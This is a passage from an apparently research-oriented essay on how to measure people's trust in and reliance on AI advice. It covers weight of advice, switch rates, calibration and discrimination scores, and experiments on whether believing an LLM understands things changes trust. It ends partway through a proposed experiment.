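weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say the tenant guesses that her landlord can deduct $200 for a stained carpet. The chatbot estimates $400, and she settles on $250. The weight of advice is the $50 she moved divided by the $200 gap between her guess and the chatbot's estimate, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its figure. The measure is popular, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples.

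According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, so on average people give their own estimates more weight than the advice. But a mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) therefore models two stages. People first decline the advice, adopt it or decide to compromise, and only those who compromise choose how far to move. When Himmelstein applied this model to earlier data in which people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people, the preference came from the first stage.

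The weight of advice also depends on how far the advice is from the person's own estimate. Schultze and colleagues (2015) describe earlier studies in which people gave less weight to more distant advice. If the tenant had guessed $399, moving one dollar to the advised $400 would have given her a weight of 1, and if she had guessed $400, the formula would have divided by zero.

### Why switching isn't the same as trusting

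Both scores measure reliance, and only indirectly trust, because people can switch for other reasons. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that advice-taking depends on people's confidence in their first answer as well as on their trust in the advice. If the tenant is guessing between two answers and thinks the chatbot is right 55% of the time, she should switch whenever they disagree. Her switch rate would be 100%, even though she thinks the chatbot is only slightly better than chance. A housing lawyer who thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time might hardly ever switch, because she is even more confident in her own answers.

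*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people also accept advice from systems they have reservations about. Stated reliance is only loosely related to observed reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Switching to a system's answer also can't, on its own, show whether someone believes the system understands the question, since people can also switch to an answer from a database.

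Researchers can narrow the gap between behaviour and trust by recording participants' confidence before the advice appears and comparing those who were equally sure of their first answers. They can also pay participants for correct answers, so that accepting bad advice costs them money. Without stakes, switching to the advised answer involves little of the vulnerability that trust requires.

Whether a high switch rate is good depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. Someone who switches in nine disagreements out of ten will do well if the AI is right in 95% of them and badly if it is right in 30%. Refusing to switch can be a mistake too. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate.

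### Two scores for appropriate reliance

To find out whether people switch at the right times, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide the disagreements into two groups and score each separately:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

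Schemmer and colleagues leave out questions where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the tenant and the chatbot choose the same answer and she keeps it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the chatbot or on her own judgment.

Suppose two users each disagree with an AI on 100 questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so either the user or the AI is right. For each user, the AI is right on 60 questions and the user is right on 40.

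| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 35 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 23 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Switch rate | 58% | 58% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35/60 = 0.58 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 17/40 = 0.43 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Right answers at the end | 35 + 17 = 52 | 48 + 30 = 78 |

The switch rate doesn't distinguish these users, but B ends with 26 more right answers. A would have got 60 right, more than she did, by following the AI every time. She accepts 58% of the right advice and 57.5% of the wrong advice, about what she would get by switching at random 58% of the time. B accepts 80% of the right advice and only 25% of the wrong advice.

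Reporting both scores is important because a user who never changes an answer has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1, and one who always changes it has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1. A quick check is to subtract the share of wrong advice accepted from the share of right advice accepted. A difference of 0 means that a user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The difference is 0.01 for A and 0.55 for B.

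This check changes how one interprets Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They recruited 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct answer. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. For about half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

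| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw only the advice accepted 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, so they mostly kept their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% of wrong advice these people rejected as a sign that they could recognise it as wrong. With highlighting, the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 1.5 points to about 8, a modest improvement, and the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant.

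The second group followed more of the right advice, but trust ratings hardly differed between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would have missed this effect. Across the whole sample, higher reported trust was weakly linked to accepting more advice, both right and wrong. One of the four trust items was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which the second tenant might rate low even if she thought the advice was good.

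The task may have kept switching low. People who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the AI's advice than people who see it straight away. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting what people would have answered alone from the answers of others who worked without AI. People then don't have to answer before seeing the advice, but the scores depend on the prediction. The reviews were also very hard to judge. People working alone were right only about 55% of the time, so they had little knowledge to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

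A rise in one score isn't enough to show that trust is better calibrated. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but also to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People seem to have followed the AI more in general.

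*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often can raise an overall reliance score.

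### Scoring stated confidence

In a two-option task, a person either switches or doesn't, but their expectations can be stronger or weaker. A researcher can therefore ask how likely they think each answer is to be right. Their estimate is close to the expectation part of trust, and the second tenant can give one without supposing that the chatbot has a mind.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to do this for 40 questions each. Some people saw multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, with answers and explanations by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, two older LLMs. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.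 For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then scored the people's confidence and the model's confidence in the same two ways. The first score, called expected calibration error, shows how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

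calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

For instance, suppose the tenant gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. She gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and half of them are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

The second score, the AUC, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A person can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and the tenant says "60%" about every answer, her calibration error is 0, but her ratings don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

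The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence match its accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps appeared with all three models:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
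| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People given ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They were mostly overconfident in the model on the multiple-choice questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers.

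The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, in which the models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation began with a surer phrase, and also when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5's answers, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. But the extra words didn't help people spot mistakes. Across the models, discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

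Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write convincing explanations for doubtful answers. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. A model that has already given an answer may also write whatever explanation best fits that answer.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. Both gaps shrank, which is promising, but this was a simulation. Nobody in the experiment used a model that always worded its confidence this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure" and "sure" to get good scores on the same data, though other cut-offs tended to help to a lesser degree.

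The overconfidence result also needs care, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The GPT-4o model got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A participant who expected the usual 85% would have looked overconfident, despite being right about how the model normally performs. The harder questions are less likely to explain the poor discrimination, because the model's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the same questions.

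Better calibration also didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording helped people see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find better ones. Outside an experiment, they could look the answer up if they thought it was worth the effort.

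Current models make fewer mistakes than these three did, but their confidence still doesn't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that discrimination scores for models' confidence are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. So even a user whose confidence perfectly matched the model's would sometimes trust a wrong answer.

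These scores also measure only part of calibrated trust, which should change when the system's reliability changes. Steyvers and colleagues kept reliability constant for each participant. A researcher could make the AI less accurate halfway through, show people the correct answers as they go, and see how quickly their confidence and switch rates fall.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

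Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. User A, for example, gets 52 answers right, more than the 40 she would have got alone but fewer than the AI's 60, which suggests she relies on the AI too little. Yet she also accepts 23 pieces of wrong advice, which is overreliance under the usual definition.

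The usual definition also sets a standard that may be impossible to meet. If nothing distinguishes the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, the best policy is to accept all 100 and end with 60 right. That policy gives a relative self-reliance of 0, the lowest possible score, even though no one could do better with the same information.

Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it. They call the switch rate the reliance level, and they say that people over-rely or under-rely when theirs is above or below the ideal one. To see how this works, suppose that 60 of the 100 disagreements are about ordinary leases, where the AI is right 54 times, and 40 are about unusual leases, where it is right 6 times. Nothing else helps to identify wrong advice. Counting one point for each right answer, the results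 are:

| Decision-maker | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI, the better of the two fixed policies (rational baseline) | 60 |
| Follows the AI on ordinary leases only (rational benchmark) | 54 + 34 = 88 |
| Does as well as possible with exactly 58 switches | 86.4 |
| User A | 52 |
| User B | 78 |

The ideal reliance level is 60%, so both users under-rely slightly, but this has little effect. In the third row, someone who switches 58 times, always on ordinary leases, would get 86.4 right answers on average, only 1.6 below the best possible result. Guo and colleagues call this difference the reliance loss. The rest of each user's shortfall, 34.4 answers for A and 8.4 for B, is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases.

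They divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 28 here, to compare different experiments. The reliance loss is then 0.06 for both users, while the discrimination loss is 1.23 for A and 0.30 for B. A needs to learn to recognise an unusual lease, since telling her to trust the AI a little more or less would hardly help.

The method changed the interpretation of some earlier experiments. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school entrance exam, and explanations of the advice didn't improve their results. The researchers suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a 2019 experiment with hotel reviews by Vivian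 Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining their judgements. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown much about how well people do this.

The ideal decision-maker is the weak point, because every question in a real experiment may be different and researchers have to estimate what someone could have learned from each one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assume the ideal decision-maker knew the results in the data, which sets the benchmark too high and can make ordinary people look worse at discriminating than they are. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions.

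### Three labels for the same answer

Researchers haven't agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten of the experiments used the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also includes the first answer but leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed. Two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on people is beneficial or harmful and has a label for every case.

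| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
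| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the first row, someone corrects a mistake with the AI's help. This counts as "over-reliance" under the dominance view, whereas only errors count under the other two. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance across studies therefore has to check which view each study used.

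How shared mistakes are counted can change the over-reliance rate a lot. Suppose user B also answers 20 questions on which she and the AI make the same mistake, and she keeps her answer each time. On the traditional view, the AI gave wrong advice 60 times and B ended up with its answer 30 times, so she over-relied in 50% of cases. On the appropriateness view, which leaves out the 20 shared mistakes, she over-relied in 10 of 40 cases, or 25%.

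The lower figure better measures how often the AI misled her, because she would have made the 20 shared mistakes anyway. But the AI's agreement with those mistakes can still do harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. If B became more confident in her wrong answers after the AI confirmed them, she might be less likely to look them up. Confidence ratings before and after the advice would show any such increase, even though her answers didn't change.

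Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise. Most measured single decisions rather than how reliance develops over time. Nearly all of this work assumes that advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it. A letter to a landlord doesn't fit that assumption, because the tenant can keep two paragraphs, soften the third and delete a citation.

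### What usage logs add

Companies that run AI systems can observe people doing their own work, where mistakes have real consequences. They can record how often users approve a system's proposed actions, how much of a draft they change, and how often they interrupt it. But edits are ambiguous, because the tenant might rewrite a correct paragraph that doesn't sound like her, or leave a wrong one alone because she didn't notice the mistake.

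Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Users could approve each of its actions or let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

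Anthropic suggests that new users rarely interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is more plausible than treating approvals as trust and interruptions as distrust, which would mean that experienced users have both more trust and more distrust. Users also interrupt for different reasons. About 32% of interruptions added missing technical information or corrected something, 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Claude classified these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from reading the conversations to check its classifications.

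The logs can't establish that users came to trust the agent more, although Anthropic says the rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". People who distrusted the agent from the start may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, and others may just have grown tired of clicking "approve". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check, rather than user approval, has been the default on most plans since late October 2026, so users who run the agent without manual approval may not have chosen to.

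### Which measure to use

A study of the second tenant could start by asking how many of the chatbot's answers she expects to be right. It could then give her an advice-taking task on tenancy law, with money at stake and a confidence rating for each answer. If she expects nine answers in ten to be right, switches readily when she is unsure of her own, and still catches some mistakes, there is good evidence that she trusts the chatbot and does so with some discrimination. The choice of score depends on what the researcher wants to know:

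| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does she act on the AI's answers? | Switch rate | Depends on her confidence in her own answers |
| How far does the AI's estimate move hers? | Weight of advice, with the shares who decline, adopt and compromise | Unstable when the advice is close to her first estimate |
| Does she accept right advice and reject wrong advice? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together | Either score alone can reward always switching or never switching |
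| Does she expect the right number of mistakes? | Calibration error of her stated confidence | The questions should be as hard as the ones she normally asks |
| Can she tell which answers are wrong? | AUC of her stated confidence | Spotting a wrong answer doesn't mean knowing the right one |
| Would it help her to rely more or less, or to choose better when to rely? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Depends on an estimate of the best possible result |
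| What does she do in everyday use? | Logs of approvals, edits and interruptions | Logs seldom show her reasons or whether the output was right |
| Does she rely on the AI because she trusts it? | Stated expectations and switching, with real stakes and easy checking | No single behavioural score answers this |

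## Testing whether belief in understanding changes trust in factual advice

The second tenant thinks her chatbot only strings words together, yet she expects nine out of ten of its letters to be good. She might expect this whether or not she thought it understood them, because nine in ten is roughly what she has seen. Or she might expect all ten to be good if she came to believe that it understands what a deposit is. To find out which is true of people like her, researchers have to measure belief and trust in the same people, then change the belief and see whether trust changes too.

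### Who takes ChatGPT's advice

Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Steve Fleming took the first step toward testing this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Their 410 participants, US adults recruited in summer 2024, rated ChatGPT's mental capacities and did an advice-taking task. The researchers had planned to use 200 people, but the result for consciousness was inconclusive, so they kept recruiting up to a limit of 500. They then excluded 90, mostly people who couldn't reliably report what ChatGPT had just advised.

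In the task, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier. It differed from 39% of first answers, and participants switched in 58% of those cases.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often. For someone who attributed almost no experience to it, rating its intelligence 25 points higher on a 100-point scale went with a switch rate about 8 percentage points higher. The evidence for this relationship is strong, but the relationship is modest. Switch rates had a standard deviation of about 37 points across people, so 8 points is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues nonetheless call the relationship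 strong.

Among people who rated ChatGPT equally intelligent, those who thought it more capable of experiences such as happiness or fear tended to switch to its advice less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, which would make it less useful for questions about population figures.

Participants also rated the extent to which ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and 43% chose the lowest possible answer. The correlation between these ratings and switching was −0.10. This is good evidence that people who attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT don't take more of its advice, because the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. The correlation is too weak to establish that they take less.

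The pattern was different when participants rated their trust in ChatGPT's advice at the end. Those who attributed more consciousness to it reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.25 for its advice in general but only 0.11 for its advice on the countries. Perhaps people thinking about advice in general had personal matters in mind, where a conscious adviser might seem better. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything, which makes their ratings correlate but doesn't make them switch. Either way, a researcher who asked only the general question would have concluded that people who see a chatbot as more conscious trust it more, which doesn't match how participants behaved.

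The first tenant, who is sure only that her chatbot feels nothing, is therefore ordinary. Her belief is no reason to expect her to ignore its factual advice.

### What the correlations leave open

The study doesn't show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT makes people take its advice. Someone who knows little geography might switch answers often and also be easily impressed by anything that answers geography questions. Participants didn't rate their confidence in their first answers, so the researchers couldn't compare people who were equally confident. The type of user may also matter, since people who often used social AI apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and switched less.

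None of the 20 capacities was understanding, which is a bigger problem for the second tenant's case. "Knowing" and "reasoning" come closest, but "knowing" is close to giving right answers. A participant who said that ChatGPT knows things may only have meant that it would get Colombia and Germany right. If so, the study confirmed what nobody doubted, that people follow advice they expect to be right.

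The advice was also no more accurate than the participants' own first answers (62.5% right versus 62.7%). Since each question had only two possible answers, the advice was right in about half of the disagreements. Switching therefore barely improved accuracy, and 63.1% of final answers were right. The study can't show whether people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT relied on it more wisely, because there was no better policy for when to follow its advice. Participants also didn't learn the correct answers during the study and faced no penalty for mistakes.

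### Videos that present LLMs as machines, tools or companions

To find out whether belief in an AI's understanding affects trust, researchers have to change that belief for some people and not for others. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did this with three videos, each under five minutes. One explained how LLMs produce text, another described the tasks they suit as tools, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated LLMs from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities.

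The companion video changed people's beliefs slightly. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Yet they reported the lowest trust in LLMs' outputs, at 4.31 out of 7, while people who had watched the tool video reported the highest, at 4.77.

A video can make people see more of a mind in LLMs without making them trust the output more, but belief in understanding could still affect trust. The companion video raised both emotional and cognitive ratings, and Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest that these might affect trust in opposite directions. The tool video also gave people information about performance by telling them what LLMs are good for.

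In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 people who used LLMs at most a couple of times a week, and tested what they did. Participants answered eight hard questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. The videos made no detectable difference to how often people's answers matched Theta's:

| Video | Answers that matched Theta's |
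|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Contradictions in Theta's explanations had a much larger effect, reducing agreement from 85% to 62%. The drop was even larger among viewers of the machine video, who agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent answers. This suggests that thinking of an LLM as a machine makes people read its answers more critically without making them reject good ones, which is useful if the result holds up.

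The null result for the videos is weaker evidence than it looks. In an exploratory analysis, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs agreed with Theta slightly more often, while attributing emotional capacities had no detectable link with agreement. By my calculation, a cognitive rating one point higher would raise a person's agreement from 75% to about 78%. But the companion video raised those ratings by only about half a point in the first study. Even if the link were entirely causal, the video would have raised agreement by about 1.5 percentage points, far too little for a study of this size to detect.

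There is also evidence that using a system changes how intelligent people think it is. Some people rated LLMs before working with Theta and others afterwards. Those who rated them afterwards gave lower cognitive ratings, both among people who had watched the companion video (5.41, compared with 5.83 before the task) and among those who had watched the tool video (4.79, compared with 5.33). Seeing a system contradict itself probably makes it seem less intelligent, so part of any correlation between attributed intelligence and reliance may come from performance that people have already seen.

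### Mental words, a voice and the word "I"

Wording alone can also suggest that a product has a mind. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people short pitches for pairs of fictional products, such as two AI tutors. They randomly assigned one product in each pair a pitch with human-like language and the other a pitch without it. Some of the human-like pitches used mental words such as "know" or "decide". Others described the product as an agent, used biological metaphors such as "neurons", or had it "tell" users things. People chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better output.

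Overall, people were no more likely to choose the products with human-like descriptions. Mental words did better in the first of the two surveys, where they appeared in pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants. When people in that survey chose for their own use, they picked the version with mental words in 363 of 642 choices, or 57%, compared with the 50% we would expect if they had no preference. Suggesting that a product thinks may have made it more appealing, but with four kinds of language and eight kinds of product, one combination could easily stand out by chance.

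A forced choice is also a poor measure of how much people trust either product. Some participants explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils. An even split could mean that the wording affected nobody, or that it attracted some people and put off as many others.

Voice and pronouns are subtler cues. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 US adults asked a simulated LLM 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some people also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Each answer began "Here's what I found" for some people and "Here's what the system found" for others.

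The voice made the system seem more human-like, by less than one point on a 25-point scale. It also made the answers seem slightly more accurate, although their content was identical. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. People rated answers with "I" slightly more accurate when they were about medication and slightly less accurate when they were about careers. Neither the voice nor "I" affected how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere.

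The 2024 analysis probably overstates how certain these small effects are. It reports a standard error of 0.004 for the voice's effect on accuracy ratings, which is implausibly small for a comparison between people whose ratings differed so much. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, re-analysed 1,485 of the same participants and found an odds ratio of 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.22. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Because the data overlap, this isn't an independent replication.

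The new analysis also makes it harder to attribute the result to a belief that the system has a mind. The voice raised ratings of how human-like and competent the system was, but Cohn and colleagues found no effect on how conscious it seemed. People may simply find a spoken answer more polished.

In the original data, people who gave the system a higher overall score for human-likeness also found it more trustworthy. But one of the five items in that score was the system's perceived competence, so some of the correlation probably arises simply because people trust systems they think are competent.

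### Telling people what an AI wants

The clearest case of a belief affecting stated trust comes from an experiment about an AI's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk to it. Within each version of the chatbot, the system was the same regardless of what people had been told.

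The share of people who believed what they were told about the chatbot was 88% among those told it was caring, 79% among those told it had no motives, and only 44% among those told it was manipulative. People who saw the chatbot as caring rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

So what people believe is happening inside a system can change how well they think it performs. However, the last comparison grouped people by the motive they perceived, not the one the researchers assigned, so a good conversation may have led people to decide both that the chatbot cared and that it was trustworthy. The belief was also about motives, not understanding, and a chatbot could mean well without understanding leases, or the reverse.

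### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied how the chatbot behaved rather than what people heard about it. They analysed data from 115 people, mostly students, who talked to a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For about half, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

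Each person tried all nine combinations and rated the chatbot after each one. The table shows how much the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose between the minimal and maximal versions:

| What the researchers raised | Trust | Perceived competence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | +2.97 | No clear effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.37 |
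| Affective empathy | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.49 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust but didn't make the chatbot seem more human, while affective empathy made it seem more human without increasing trust. These results are strong evidence against the idea that people trust a chatbot to the extent that it resembles a person.

Cognitive empathy, the closest thing here to understanding the user, did raise trust. But the middle column shows that every factor that raised trust also raised perceived competence, and the remaining factor raised neither. Warmth and cognitive empathy may therefore raise trust by making the chatbot seem more capable.

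The instructions may also have made the chatbot more capable, since a chatbot that tries to work out what someone is really asking will often give a more useful answer. The instruction to show more cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.80 but perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31, so participants mainly noticed a more competent chatbot. Kadambi and colleagues have good evidence about which behaviour earns trust, but their experiment can't show whether two people who saw the same behaviour would trust the chatbot differently if they disagreed about whether it understood anything.

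### Performance alone, or performance inferred from understanding

Two readings of this are plausible. Users may care about performance alone, in which case the second tenant expects good letters because she has already seen some, and her views on machine understanding make no difference. Or users may care about performance but infer it partly from apparent understanding. They often can't check an answer, so they judge it by whether the system seems to understand the subject.

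Three results fit the first reading. Competence had a large effect in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. In Chen and colleagues' second study, self-contradiction cut agreement by 23 points, while the videos barely changed it. Inie and colleagues found no significant overall effect.

In contrast, attributed intelligence was associated with more switching in Colombatto and colleagues' study, and attributed cognitive capacities were associated with more agreement in Chen and colleagues'. The voice experiment offers some indirect support. People rated identical answers as more accurate when they heard them read aloud, so they don't judge accuracy by content alone. Apparent understanding could also affect that judgement.

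I think the null results are weaker evidence against the second reading than they seem. Most of them concern emotions, companionship or a human-like style, and someone who infers performance from understanding has no reason to care about those when asking how many people live in Colombia. The second reading only requires people to think that a system that understands what a lease is will make fewer mistakes about leases. None of these experiments changed only that belief.

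In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in several studies that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. This appeared to be because they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Differences in how capable they thought AI was didn't explain the result. The link between knowing less and being more open to AI was weaker for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities.

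This doesn't fit either reading neatly, because it suggests that something other than expected performance draws people to AI. But people can be open to using a system without trusting its answers. The finding is more useful as a warning about comparing people who doubt that LLMs understand with people who believe they do. The doubters may have learned how LLMs work, and that knowledge could change their trust in other ways, for instance by teaching them that LLMs can invent references. To isolate the effect of the belief, researchers have to assign it at random.

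### A direct test

No experiment described here randomises the belief about understanding, keeps the system's accuracy the same for everyone, and measures both stated trust and switching. One could work like this:

1. **Change the belief.** Half the participants read a page about evidence that LLMs learn general principles, such as the small model that worked out how to add on a loop of 113 numbers. The other half read about evidence of shortcuts, such as the rough methods that Claude 3.5 combines to add 36 and 59. Both pages are true, and both examples end in the right answer, so neither implies that the system makes more mistakes. Neither mentions feelings.
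2. **Check that it changed.** Participants say how far they agree that the chatbot "has no grasp of what a deposit is, and only produces words that fit". A separate question asks whether it feels anything, and the answers to that one should be about the same in both groups.
3. **Fix the accuracy.** Everyone learns that the chatbot got 80 out of 100 questions about ordinary leases right. Everyone then sees the same advice.
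4. **Measure trust in two ways.** Participants say how many of the next ten answers they expect to be right. They then do an advice-taking task, with confidence ratings and payment for correct answers. Half the questions are about ordinary leases and half are about leases with odd clauses.

The odd clauses are there because showing everyone the chatbot's accuracy could hide the effect. If people use understanding as a clue to performance, they may stop using it once they have a record to go on. But a record on ordinary leases says little about unusual ones, so there they would still need the clue. The possible results would mean different things:

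| Do people who read about general principles trust the chatbot more? | Ordinary leases | Unusual leases |
|---|---|---|
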